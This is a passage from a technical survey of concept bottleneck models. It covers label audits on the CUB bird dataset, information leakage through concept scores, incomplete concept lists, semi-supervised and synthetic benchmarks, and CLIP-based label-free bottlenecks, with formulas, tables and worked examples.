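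Using species-level labels changes what a high concept accuracy means. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues matched these labels about 97% of the time, but a model that output exactly what the workers saw in each photograph would match those labels only 82% of the time. To do much better, a model has to output the usual leg colour even when the legs are hidden, which it can do by recognising the species. Each species has its own list of 112 labels, so a model that identified every species correctly could look up the labels and score 100% without checking the legs or wings for each trait.

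### How far the concepts alone can go

If a model really identifies birds through the listed concepts, a classifier given only those concepts should do about as well. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on the workers' labels for each image, without the photographs. The best classifier, a small neural network, named the right species in 37.5% of test cases, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Published accuracies for concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models exceed 70%.

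The authors treat 37.5% as the centre of a "reference band", not as a ceiling. The workers' labels contain errors, which make the species harder to infer. A yes-or-no label also discards detail in the photograph, such as whether a wing is pale or deep red, which a model could legitimately use. The classifiers also had only 4,796 training examples for 200 species, about 24 each, and more examples might have raised the figure. Accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't prove that a model used illegitimate information, but the labels can't explain that accuracy, so the authors use the rest of the audit to look for other explanations.

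One source is information that bypasses the concept scores. The team trained a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, on the species-level labels. It identified 76.9% of the birds. A linear classifier given only the model's 112 scores identified 69.7%, and one given the vectors identified 75.0%. With per-image labels, the gap between the full model and its scores alone was wider, at 67.5% versus 52.2%. For an ordinary bottleneck trained on species-level labels, the gap was 3.6 percentage points, part of which may come from differences in how the classifiers were trained.

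### Restricting the model to small patches

Even 69.7% is far above the reference band, so the scores must contain information about the species that the workers' labels lack. Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models to find out how that information gets into the scores. In each model, they trained the concept scores, froze them, and used a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores alone.

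The largest effect came from how much of the photograph each score could use. In a standard network, the features used to score "red wing" can depend on most or all of the image. The team replaced this network with versions in which every feature depends only on a small square patch of the 224-pixel-wide photograph.

| Area each feature can draw on | Accuracy on concepts | Species accuracy from the scores |
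|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Moving from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by about 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. Most of the lost information about species was therefore of little use for predicting the concept labels. The smaller patches are a less informative test because they can't show the shape of a wing or a multicoloured pattern. The standard network and the patch networks may also differ in more than the area they cover, so the paper does not claim to measure exactly how much each cause contributed.

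Training for species and concepts at the same time restored some of the lost information. With 33-pixel patches, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, so the scores became less accurate measures of the concepts they were named after. Koh and colleagues allowed the same trade-off when they gave concept errors less weight in joint training.

### Where the evidence for a concept comes from

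With small patches, the team could trace each score to the patch that produced it. CUB also includes the positions of 15 body parts, so they could check, for example, whether the patch for a tail attribute was near the tail. They counted a patch as a hit if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the part, and tested only attributes that were present, visible and correctly predicted.

| Body part | Hits with species-level labels | Hits with per-image labels |
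|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model mostly predicted attributes of the body, wings and tail from the head. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and the species determines every label, so the model could learn to predict wing attributes without using the wing. Because per-image labels can differ between two photographs of the same species, they weakened this shortcut, but they did not remove it. Tails and legs remained difficult, probably because they are small and at the edge of the bird.

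The audit's last test was to blur the body part that a concept refers to and see whether the concept's score fell. For comparison, the audit also blurred random areas and unrelated parts. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area. The drop was much larger for head concepts (0.755) than for concepts about other body parts (0.135).

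In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the part a concept refers to lowered that concept's score by only 0.034. A random blur lowered it half as much, and blurring an unrelated part lowered it almost as much as blurring the correct part. Yet the model changed its predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A person inspecting the scores would have seen "red wing" barely change and found nothing to explain the new prediction.

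Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections by people, but their results suggest why corrections could go wrong. If the score for "curved beak" partly represents the species, the rest of the model has learned to use it as evidence about the species. Someone who changes the score after looking at the beak is then supplying a different kind of information from what the model was trained on. The audit covers only one dataset, CUB, where species-level labels make the shortcut unusually easy. The problem may be smaller in datasets that label each image separately.

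### Labelling only some of the images

One way to use fewer labels is to annotate concepts on only some of the photographs. If $m$ of the $n$ photographs have concept labels, the total falls from $n(k+1)$ to $n + mk$. In the example at the start of this section, labelling concepts on 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs reduces the total from 1,010,000 to 110,000.

*Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) uses a fixed set of concept-labelled examples to extract a concept-based model from an already trained network. An analyst can study this model to see which concepts the network has learned and how it uses them. Having people label only the most informative examples could further reduce the labelling effort, but the paper leaves this to future work.

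Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a concept embedding model on images that all have a label for the final answer. Only a few also have concept labels, and the method estimates the missing concept labels in two ways.

The first estimate comes from similar images. An image encoder turns each photograph into a vector, and the program finds the concept-labelled photographs whose vectors are closest. It then averages their labels, giving nearer photographs more weight:

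$$\tilde{a}_i(x) = \sum_j w_j\, a_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1/d(x, x_j)}{\sum_l 1/d(x, x_l)}.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the label for concept $i$ on the labelled photograph $x_j$, $d$ is the distance between two photographs' vectors, and both sums run over the nearest photographs. Suppose the three nearest are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives them weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the first two show stripes and the third doesn't, the estimated label for "striped" is 0.75.

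This estimate can be right for the wrong reason, since two photographs may be similar because of their backgrounds. The second estimate therefore uses the model's own vector for the concept. The program compares this vector with the features at each position in the image, which gives a heat map, then averages the map and marks the concept as present if the average passes a threshold. Training penalises disagreement between the two estimates:

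$$L = L_Y + \lambda_1 L_C + \lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}.$$

$L_Y$ and $L_C$ are the losses for the answer and the known concept labels, as in the joint bottleneck. $L_{\text{align}}$ measures the disagreement, and the two constants set the relative weights of these terms.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. Each cell gives concept accuracy, then final-answer accuracy, in per cent. The last row gives results for a standard concept embedding model trained with all the concept labels.

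| Images with concept labels | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | Blood cells | Skin lesions (Derm7pt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per class | 89.0 / 66.7 | 85.1 / 89.0 | 91.5 / 99.1 | 66.6 / 66.8 |
| 5% | 90.0 / 67.4 | 95.4 / 89.4 | 93.5 / 99.6 | 71.0 / 68.8 |
| 10% | 90.9 / 67.7 | 96.5 / 89.8 | 94.0 / 99.7 | 73.7 / 70.1 |
| 15% | 91.5 / 68.4 | 96.8 / 90.5 | 94.4 / 99.7 | 73.9 / 72.6 |
| 20% | 92.1 / 70.1 | 96.8 / 90.4 | 94.4 / 99.7 | 76.5 / 74.6 |
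| All | 96.4 / 79.8 | 95.9 / 87.0 | 95.3 / 99.7 | 77.2 / 75.9 |

With 10% of the labels, the model lost an average of about 2.4 points on concepts and 4 on answers, but it lost 12 points in species accuracy on birds. The most encouraging result was on skin lesions, where a fifth of the labels brought the model within about one point of full labelling on both measures.

The bird results are probably weak evidence that the method reduces the need for concept labels. If Hu and colleagues used the species-level labels, as most work on CUB does, one labelled image per species already provides all 22,400 distinct concept values. Every other image has a species label, so a program could then copy the correct values to it. The method instead estimated them from neighbouring images and got some wrong.

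The blood-cell results, like the audit, show that accurate answers can hide inaccurate concept predictions. When Hu and colleagues removed the heat-map estimate and had concept labels for one image per class, concept accuracy fell from 91.5% to 57.8%, but the model still gave the right answer 99.5% of the time.

### Benchmarks with perfect labels

On real photographs, a poor result may be due to the model or to the labels, and researchers often can't tell which. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by generating its own data, so every concept label is correct unless the researchers deliberately make it wrong. They can also hide labels, either at random or more often when a concept is present.

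In one benchmark, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types, "Glorps" and "Drents". A known rule determines a robot's type from features such as its head shape, feet and knees, with a little randomness. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. A concept bottleneck trained on the true concepts was right 84.5% of the time alone, and 92.0% after the researchers gave it the true values of the concepts it was uncertain about.

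The researchers then replaced the perfect corrections with imperfect ones. A simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept recovered 42% of the possible gain. A language model that looked at the pictures was also right on about 80% of concepts, but it recovered only 11%. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, where it did no better than chance. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, the gains swapped too. An average such as SkinCon's 94% agreement is therefore a poor guide to how useful the labels are, because errors matter far more on the concepts that decide the answer.

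Label quality also affected how correcting a bottleneck's concepts changed its accuracy. When a vision-language model supplied the training labels, replacing the bottleneck's uncertain concepts with the true values lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Replacing the bottleneck's graded scores with its own yes-or-no answers, which changed none of its conclusions about the concepts, still lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the true values. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the extra information in the graded scores.

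A check on real images showed a similar pattern. Correcting every concept raised accuracy on skin lesions from 69.0% to 83.8% with clinicians' labels, but lowered it from 69.7% to 68.8% with machine-made labels.

In the second benchmark, small errors add up over a long list of concepts. The model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The board is valid only if all 27 hold. When the researchers made the images blurrier, the accuracy of the concept predictions fell from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. The share of boards that the bottleneck could classify without help, at a target accuracy of 99%, fell from 80% to 59%.

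Label errors compound in the same way as those prediction errors. If each label is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all 27 labels for a board will be right 58% of the time. For a list of 112 labels, like the one for the birds, the figure is 10%. In most tasks, a single error matters less than in Sudoku, where one violation determines the answer.

Errors in the labels for the final answer can do less harm if people already know the rule for deriving that answer from the concepts. In one experiment, up to 30% of the valid-or-invalid training labels were flipped. An ordinary network lost about 20 points of accuracy, a bottleneck that had to learn the rule lost about 5, and a bottleneck with the rule built in lost none.

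These benchmarks are simpler than real tasks, and the authors warn that their accuracies may be too optimistic. They are mainly useful for isolating causes of error, and one of these, a concept missing from the list, can't be fixed by labelling the listed concepts more accurately. A further test with the robots simulated annotators who had seen only six of the ten kinds of foot and had listed each as a separate concept, instead of listing "pointy" and "flat". Every label was correct, but 40% of the test robots had a kind of foot that was not on the list. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right on only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others.

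## What goes wrong when the concept list is incomplete, from 2021

Suppose a model has to tell apart ten kinds of animal, all equally common, using listed concepts such as "striped", "hoofed" and "maned". Eight of the animals each have their own combination of concepts. Horses and donkeys agree on every concept, because whoever wrote the list left out "long ears". A predictor that sees only the correct yes-or-no values can name the other eight animals every time, but it has to guess between horses and donkeys. Its accuracy is therefore at most

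$$\frac{8}{10} + \frac{2}{10} \times \frac{1}{2} = 90\%.$$

Only adding a concept that distinguishes horses from donkeys can raise this limit. "Has a tail" wouldn't help, since both animals have one. Neither would more careful labels for the listed concepts or a better predictor.

Real models often exceed such limits. When they do, the predictor must be getting information about the answer beyond what the named concepts describe.

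### Measuring completeness

A list is complete if it contains everything needed to reproduce the answer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a score for a set of concept vectors in a trained network:

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{network}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

$A_{\text{network}}$ is the network's ordinary accuracy and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the accuracy when a small extra network approximates a layer's activations from the concept scores alone and the original network's later layers produce an answer from that approximation. In the animal example, if the original network is always right and the concept scores are yes-or-no values, the completeness score is (0.9 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.89.

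The completeness score measures a set of concepts as a whole. Yeh and colleagues give the example of an answer that depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present, when each concept is present half of the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each concept except one is present can still only guess the answer, so nine concepts out of ten would score 0 and all ten would score 1. TCAV, which tests concepts one at a time, could give ten concepts high scores without showing that they are together enough to predict the answer.

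A high completeness score doesn't guarantee that the named properties are sufficient, because it is calculated from graded concept scores, which can contain information beyond the properties they are named after.

### How a score leaks

Suppose the model's score for "maned" is about 0.95 for horses and 0.85 for donkeys, whose manes are shorter. Both scores round to 1, which means "maned". But a predictor that receives the unrounded scores can tell the two animals apart with a threshold of 0.9, which raises its accuracy from 90% to 100%. The scores leak information that the label "maned" doesn't contain.

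Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves, even when the scores are learned without reference to the final answer. They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither concept applied to any remaining image, so the true concept labels were no help in telling odd digits from even ones. A second network, given only the two scores, still told odd from even correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

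A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it gives the image's position along one direction. Scores for several concepts give positions along several directions, which together can describe much of the image. To show that the concepts needn't mean anything, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of images and used the side on which each image fell as a "concept". The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using 0, 1, 6 and 7.

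| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the pixels reached 99% accuracy. Sinha and Zhang describe the paper as finding more leakage from yes-or-no values than from soft ones, but these figures suggest the opposite. Still, a hundred meaningless yes-or-no labels gave 78% accuracy, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a list of concepts suits the task.

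A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent concepts, each present half of the time, and the answer was "yes" when at least two were present. They left one concept off the list. When the two remaining concepts agree, which happens half of the time, they determine the answer. Otherwise, it depends on the missing one. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, and a classifier trained on the two true labels reached it. (The paper's appendix puts the limit at about 83%, which appears to be an error.) Yet jointly trained bottlenecks with only those two concepts exceeded 90% when concept errors had a low weight in training. Each of the two concept scores also partly predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

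Concept whitening, which gives each concept an axis uncorrelated with the others, did not prevent leakage in the paper's tests. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other, as a number and its square can.

Rounding every score to yes or no is a more direct remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested it on artificial data whose concept labels carry no information about the answer. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding them reduced it to about 50%, as it should. For the ten animals, rounding would bring back the 90% limit.

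### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, the 2025 paper by Parisini and colleagues, measures leakage with mutual information, written $I(a; b)$, which is the number of bits that knowing $a$ tells us about $b$. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give two measures, in which any negative value counts as zero:

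$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{I(h_i; y) - I(a_i; y)}{H(y)}$$

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \frac{I(h_i; h_j) - I(a_i; a_j)}{\sqrt{H(h_i)\,H(h_j)}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the true label for a concept, $h_i$ is the model's score for it, $y$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a quantity. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures extra information about the answer. Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures extra information that two concept scores share.

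We can calculate CTL for the concept "maned". Identifying one of ten equally common animals takes $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. If five of the animals have manes, the true label provides 1 bit. If the score is 0.1 for the five animals without manes, 0.85 for donkeys and 0.95 for the other four, the score provides 1.36 bits. CTL is the extra 0.36 bits divided by 3.32, or about 0.11.

The complete list is missing less information than this suggests. It doesn't answer one yes-or-no question for a fifth of the images, an average of 0.2 bits per image. The score for "maned" gained 0.36 bits because it also separates donkeys from three other maned animals, which the rest of the list already did. CTL checks one concept at a time, so it doesn't measure how much of the leaked information was missing from the list. It can also be zero despite leakage, if the model predicts a concept badly and the loss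 of legitimate information cancels the gain from leakage.

Moreau and colleagues measured both kinds of leakage in a bottleneck that sorts news articles with pictures. Concepts the model predicted poorly leaked more about the answer, and those that leaked about the answer also tended to leak about one another. Researchers disagree about whether leakage between concepts is ever useful. Parisini and colleagues suggest that it may help a model correct its errors, since one concept's score can make up for a mistake in another. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that well-controlled leakage about the answer can help when the concepts are insufficient, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

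### An unnamed channel beside the list

If the concept list lacks information the task needs, a designer can give the model a separate place to represent it. Sinha and Zhang describe two proposals from 2022 that do this. Sawada and Nakamura blamed leakage on the small size of the bottleneck and added concepts that the model learns without labels. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, so that the model predicts the answer from the image as well as from the concepts. Both designs are intended to free the scores for the named concepts from having to carry other information.

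Adding an extra channel doesn't ensure this. Mahinpei and colleagues had already added one, an unlabelled number, to their model that lacked a concept. How well that number predicted the missing concept varied too much between training runs to be reliable. The two named scores still predicted the missing concept with an AUC of nearly 0.7, only slightly lower than before the number was added.

The channel can also carry enough information for the predictor to ignore the concepts. In the animal example, it only needs to distinguish horses from donkeys, but if it can take ten different values, it can identify the animal by itself. The model would still display accurate scores for "striped" and "hoofed", but correcting them would not change its answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) found a similar problem in a bottleneck for the bird photographs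 with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers, where correcting the concepts after ordinary joint training hardly improved the model's answers.

### Whether some leakage is necessary

Espinosa Zarlenga nevertheless argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model restricted to such a list will be inaccurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model just because it is easy to interpret. Researchers should therefore aim for "benign leakage", which satisfies two conditions.

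Let $C$ be the true concepts, $X$ the image and $Y$ the answer. Divide the model's representation of each concept into $\bar{C}_i$, the part that a person overwrites when correcting the concept, and $R_i$, the part that stays. Together, the parts that stay are $R$. The first condition is sufficiency:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the listed concepts must be in the part that corrections leave alone. The other condition is localization:

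$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

Here $\hat{C}_{-i}$ and $C_{-i}$ are the representations and true values of all the other concepts. The part a person overwrites must contribute what the concept itself would, so that correcting it has the expected effect.

To encourage both sufficiency and localization, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. For each training image, it penalises wrong answers the model gives when all the concept scores are replaced with their true labels. The unnamed numbers then only need to supply what the labels lack. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this term gives sufficiency. The argument for localization is a conjecture, supported by experiments, that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that using the true label is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere.

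With the extra term, the model with 500 unlabelled numbers began to respond to corrections. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck limited to the same 22 concepts. The two models' concept scores were almost equally accurate, and they weighted concepts similarly. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models, about as many as between two bottlenecks trained from different random seeds. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0.

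These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. They are weaker evidence about interpretability, because they used the species-level labels, which allow a model to predict a wing's colour from the bird's head, and neither concept accuracy nor similar weights would reveal this. Espinosa Zarlenga also replies to critics that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems wrong for a model that passes on only yes-or-no values, since its concepts fully account for its predictions, though it may perform badly.

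Each position is partly right about the ten-animal example. Suppose a model separates horses from donkeys by whether the "maned" score is above 0.9, and a person who sees a mane in a photograph of a donkey corrects the score from 0.85 to 1. The correction is accurate, but it makes the model misclassify the donkey as a horse. Leakage inside the named score is a defect here, even though it raised accuracy to 100%. Rounding the scores removes the defect but leaves the model unable to distinguish horses from donkeys.

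Suppose the model stores the difference between horses and donkeys in an unnamed number that corrections don't touch. The model is always right and correcting "maned" does no harm, so both conditions for benign leakage hold. The concepts are enough to explain the answer for eight of the animals, but for horses and donkeys a user knows only that the unnamed number separates them. That number might encode the length of the ears, or it might encode the presence of a rider, since many of the horses in the photographs have one. A model that relied on riders would also satisfy the conditions on these photographs, but it would fail on horses without riders. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but regards them as a problem for neural networks in general.

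An unnamed channel is therefore reasonable where accuracy matters most, provided its designers report how often it determines the answer. It is a poor choice for a model meant to rule out hidden reasons for its answers.

### Choosing a better list

The alternative is to improve the list. If each class has a fixed set of concept values, a program can check before training for classes with identical values, such as horses and donkeys. For a trained model, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that experts should revise the concepts when soft scores predict the answer better than yes-or-no values do. Both checks show that something is missing, but a person still has to work out what it is, for example by comparing horses with donkeys and noticing the ears.

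Accuracy alone can hide even an absurd list. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained bottlenecks to recognise 100 kinds of object using random strings of letters, or terms from Roman law, as the "concepts". Accuracy was still above 85%. These models calculate the concept scores as a weighted sum of the image's features, $W_c f(x)$, and the answer as a weighted sum of the scores, so the whole calculation is

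$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x).$$

With enough concepts, the product of the two sets of weights can equal any single set $W$, so the model can do anything an ordinary linear classifier can. When the concepts were irrelevant, adding a nonlinear step before the concept scores lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so the irrelevant concepts still carried information.

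Tapli and colleagues also propose a test to run before training. A vision-language model scores how well each concept fits an image, and the program converts the 100 highest scores into proportions and calculates their entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts fit the image much better than the rest. For the same 100 kinds of object, entropy averaged 3.66 with relevant concepts, 4.50 with Roman law concepts and 4.57 with random strings, out of a maximum of 4.61. It was 4.31 for the birds' human-chosen attributes, much closer to the values for the irrelevant lists. The test can find concepts that don't belong on a list, but it does little to identify missing ones, so our list of animal concepts could score well without "long ears".

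### When known concepts seem to contradict each other

A missing concept may also distort the relationships between the concepts on the list. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. Moving along the surface towards one pole means moving away from the other, but going down into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both. The two concepts seem to contradict each other until the traveller adds depth as a third concept.

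To look for such contradictions, the method compares concept vectors from a bottleneck with directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned without concept labels. It measures similarity in a way that gives more weight to directions that affect the answer. Let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity between two known concepts, and let $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ be their similarities to an unnamed direction $j$. The three are "frustrated" if

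$$\text{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \text{sign}(S_{rj} S_{lj}).$$

Suppose two known concepts have a similarity of −0.3, but their similarities to the unnamed direction are 0.6 and 0.5. Both concepts point partly towards the unnamed direction but away from each other. The size of this contradiction is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the method reports the unnamed direction with the largest contradiction.

The paper also derives how a missing concept limits accuracy in a simplified model, where concepts follow bell curves and the answer depends on a weighted sum of them. The best accuracy from the known concepts alone is

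$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan \sqrt{\frac{s}{u}},$$

where $s$ is the variance in that sum that the known concepts can predict and $u$ is the rest, including noise. If the two are equal, the best accuracy is 75%. A missing concept does less harm if it is correlated with known ones in a way that reinforces their effect on the answer, because they can then partly stand in for it. If it works against them, $s$ shrinks. In 600 simulated datasets, bottlenecks were less accurate when the missing concept contradicted the known ones than when it reinforced them, while ordinary networks did about equally well in both cases.

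Parisini and colleagues then tested the method on real data. In the task of detecting sarcasm in news headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment. In the task of telling gulls from terns, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, the contradiction between the known concepts was larger without the missing concept than after the researchers added it to the model. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.0488 in each task from ten overlapping splits of the data.

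The researchers also chose each missing concept because they already knew it would conflict with the other two. Someone without that knowledge would receive an unnamed direction and have to work out what it represents. A missing concept unrelated to the known ones would produce no contradiction. If ear length is unrelated to stripes, hooves or manes, this method could miss it, even though leaving it off the list lowers accuracy by ten points.

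## Vision-language models as concept annotators, from 2022

Radiologists would have had to make another 21,340 judgements to add one concept to the knee study. A vision-language model can score the same images for a new phrase without anyone looking at them. From 2022, researchers used such scores in place of human concept labels. The scores are useful only if the model associates a phrase with the same things in the image as people do.

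### Scoring a photograph against a phrase

CLIP, the vision-language model in most of this work, consists of two networks. The image encoder $E_I$ turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder $E_T$ turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training on pictures with accompanying text moved the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To score an image $x$ for a phrase $t$, a program scales both vectors to length 1 and multiplies them number by number:

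$$s(x, t) = E_I(x) \cdot E_T(t).$$

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose the vectors have only three numbers, with (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "striped" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "wooden":

| Photograph | Image vector | Score for "striped" | Score for "wooden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| White horse | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The zebra's score for "striped" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, twice the horse's. But the horse also scores 0.48 for "wooden", although it isn't wooden. The score is better for ranking photographs by one phrase than for deciding whether a single photograph shows stripes, because it is neither a yes-or-no answer nor a probability. Real scores are much lower than these. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) kept a phrase for their largest photograph collections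 if its five best matches averaged at least 0.28.

### Phrases as concept vectors

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou proposed in 2022, leave a trained network unchanged. They calculate concept scores from its activations and train only a new last layer, which predicts the answer from those scores. The concept vectors can come from labelled example images, as in TCAV, or from CLIP's text encoder. Using the text encoder requires no image labels, because its vector for "striped" already lies in the same space as CLIP's image vectors. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the text-encoder method works only when the network is CLIP's own image encoder. An optional extra component passes on information not captured by the concepts, much like the unnamed channels in the previous section.

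LaBo, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, also passes CLIP's image–phrase scores to a final layer, but a language model writes the phrases.

### Label-free bottlenecks, step by step

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to turn any image network into a bottleneck, whether or not it came from CLIP. Their method has four steps.

To generate the concepts, the team first asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt included two worked examples, which users can reuse for every new dataset. One example listed features of a goldfish, such as "bright orange color". For "scuba diver", GPT-3's answers included "a wet suit" and "flippers".

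Filters then remove unsuitable phrases. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, shows how they work:

| Filter | Examples removed | Phrases left |
|---|---|---|
| Initial list | – | 177 |
| Longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too similar to a class name | "a cat", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Too similar to another phrase | "4 wheels" (same as "four wheels") | 154 |
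| No strong CLIP response in the training images | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Not learned accurately (checked after the third step) | "a wheel", "a bed" | 142 |

The fourth filter removed the concept "legs" even though the dataset includes horses, deer and dogs. It tests whether CLIP responds strongly to the phrase rather than whether the pictures show the thing, and CLIP responds weakly to images this small.

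In the second step, a program runs every training image through both the existing network and CLIP, and stores the network's activations and the CLIP score for each remaining phrase. These scores replace human concept labels.

The third step fits a layer that calculates concept scores as $W_c h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the existing network's activations. For concept $i$, let $q_i$ be the layer's scores for all the training images and $p_i$ the corresponding CLIP scores. The program shifts and rescales both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives $\bar{q}_i$ and $\bar{p}_i$, cubes every number, and adjusts $W_c$ to maximise the cosine similarity between them:

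$$\text{sim}_i = \frac{\bar{q}_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar{p}_i^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_i^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{p}_i^{\,3} \rVert}.$$

Cubing gives more weight to the images that match a phrase best. If two photographs have CLIP scores 1.5 and 1 standard deviations above average, their cubed scores are 3.4 and 1. The last filter removes a concept if its similarity is below 0.45 on separate validation images.

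The fourth step trains a linear layer to predict the class from the concept scores. A penalty sets most of the layer's weights to zero and leaves 25 to 35 per class, few enough for a person to read. In the ImageNet model, for example, "citrus fruit" counts towards both "orange" and "lemon", and colour concepts distinguish the two.

"Label-free" means only that the method needs no concept labels. Its last step still needs a class label for every training image, and both CLIP and GPT-3 learned from large amounts of human-written text.

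### Results in 2023

Oikarinen and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds (CUB) | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the label-free model | 128 | 824 | 211 | 2,202 | 4,505 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 86.4 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 43.7 | 72.0 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, labelled examples | 70.5 | 43.2 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, CLIP phrases | 84.5 | 56.0 | – | – | – |
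| Ordinary network | 88.8 | 70.1 | 76.7 | 48.6 | 76.1 |

Labelling 4,505 concepts by hand across ImageNet's more than one million training images would take over 4.5 billion judgements. The label-free models did not need these judgements and took between a few minutes and 20 hours to build on a single graphics processor.

People could also correct the models. One model called a strainer in a photograph a poke bonnet because the image scored high for "a hat", and the team changed the prediction by setting that score to zero. After inspecting some of the ImageNet model's errors, the team also changed ten weights in its last layer, which corrected 38 predictions on the validation images but made 17 correct ones wrong. Other errors couldn't be fixed in these ways because the concept list lacked a necessary concept. For example, telling two species of snake apart may depend on fine patterns that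 are hard to put into words, in which case there is no phrase to give CLIP.

To check the names, Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten highest-scoring images for each of the bottleneck's 4,505 ImageNet concepts. Workers agreed that the name matched the images in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% when a CLIP-based program had named the units of an ordinary network. Four of the paper's authors, rating a sample without knowing which model it came from, were stricter but also preferred the bottleneck. The highest-scoring images can't show how often a detector misses its concept, as Fong and Vedaldi had argued about single units.

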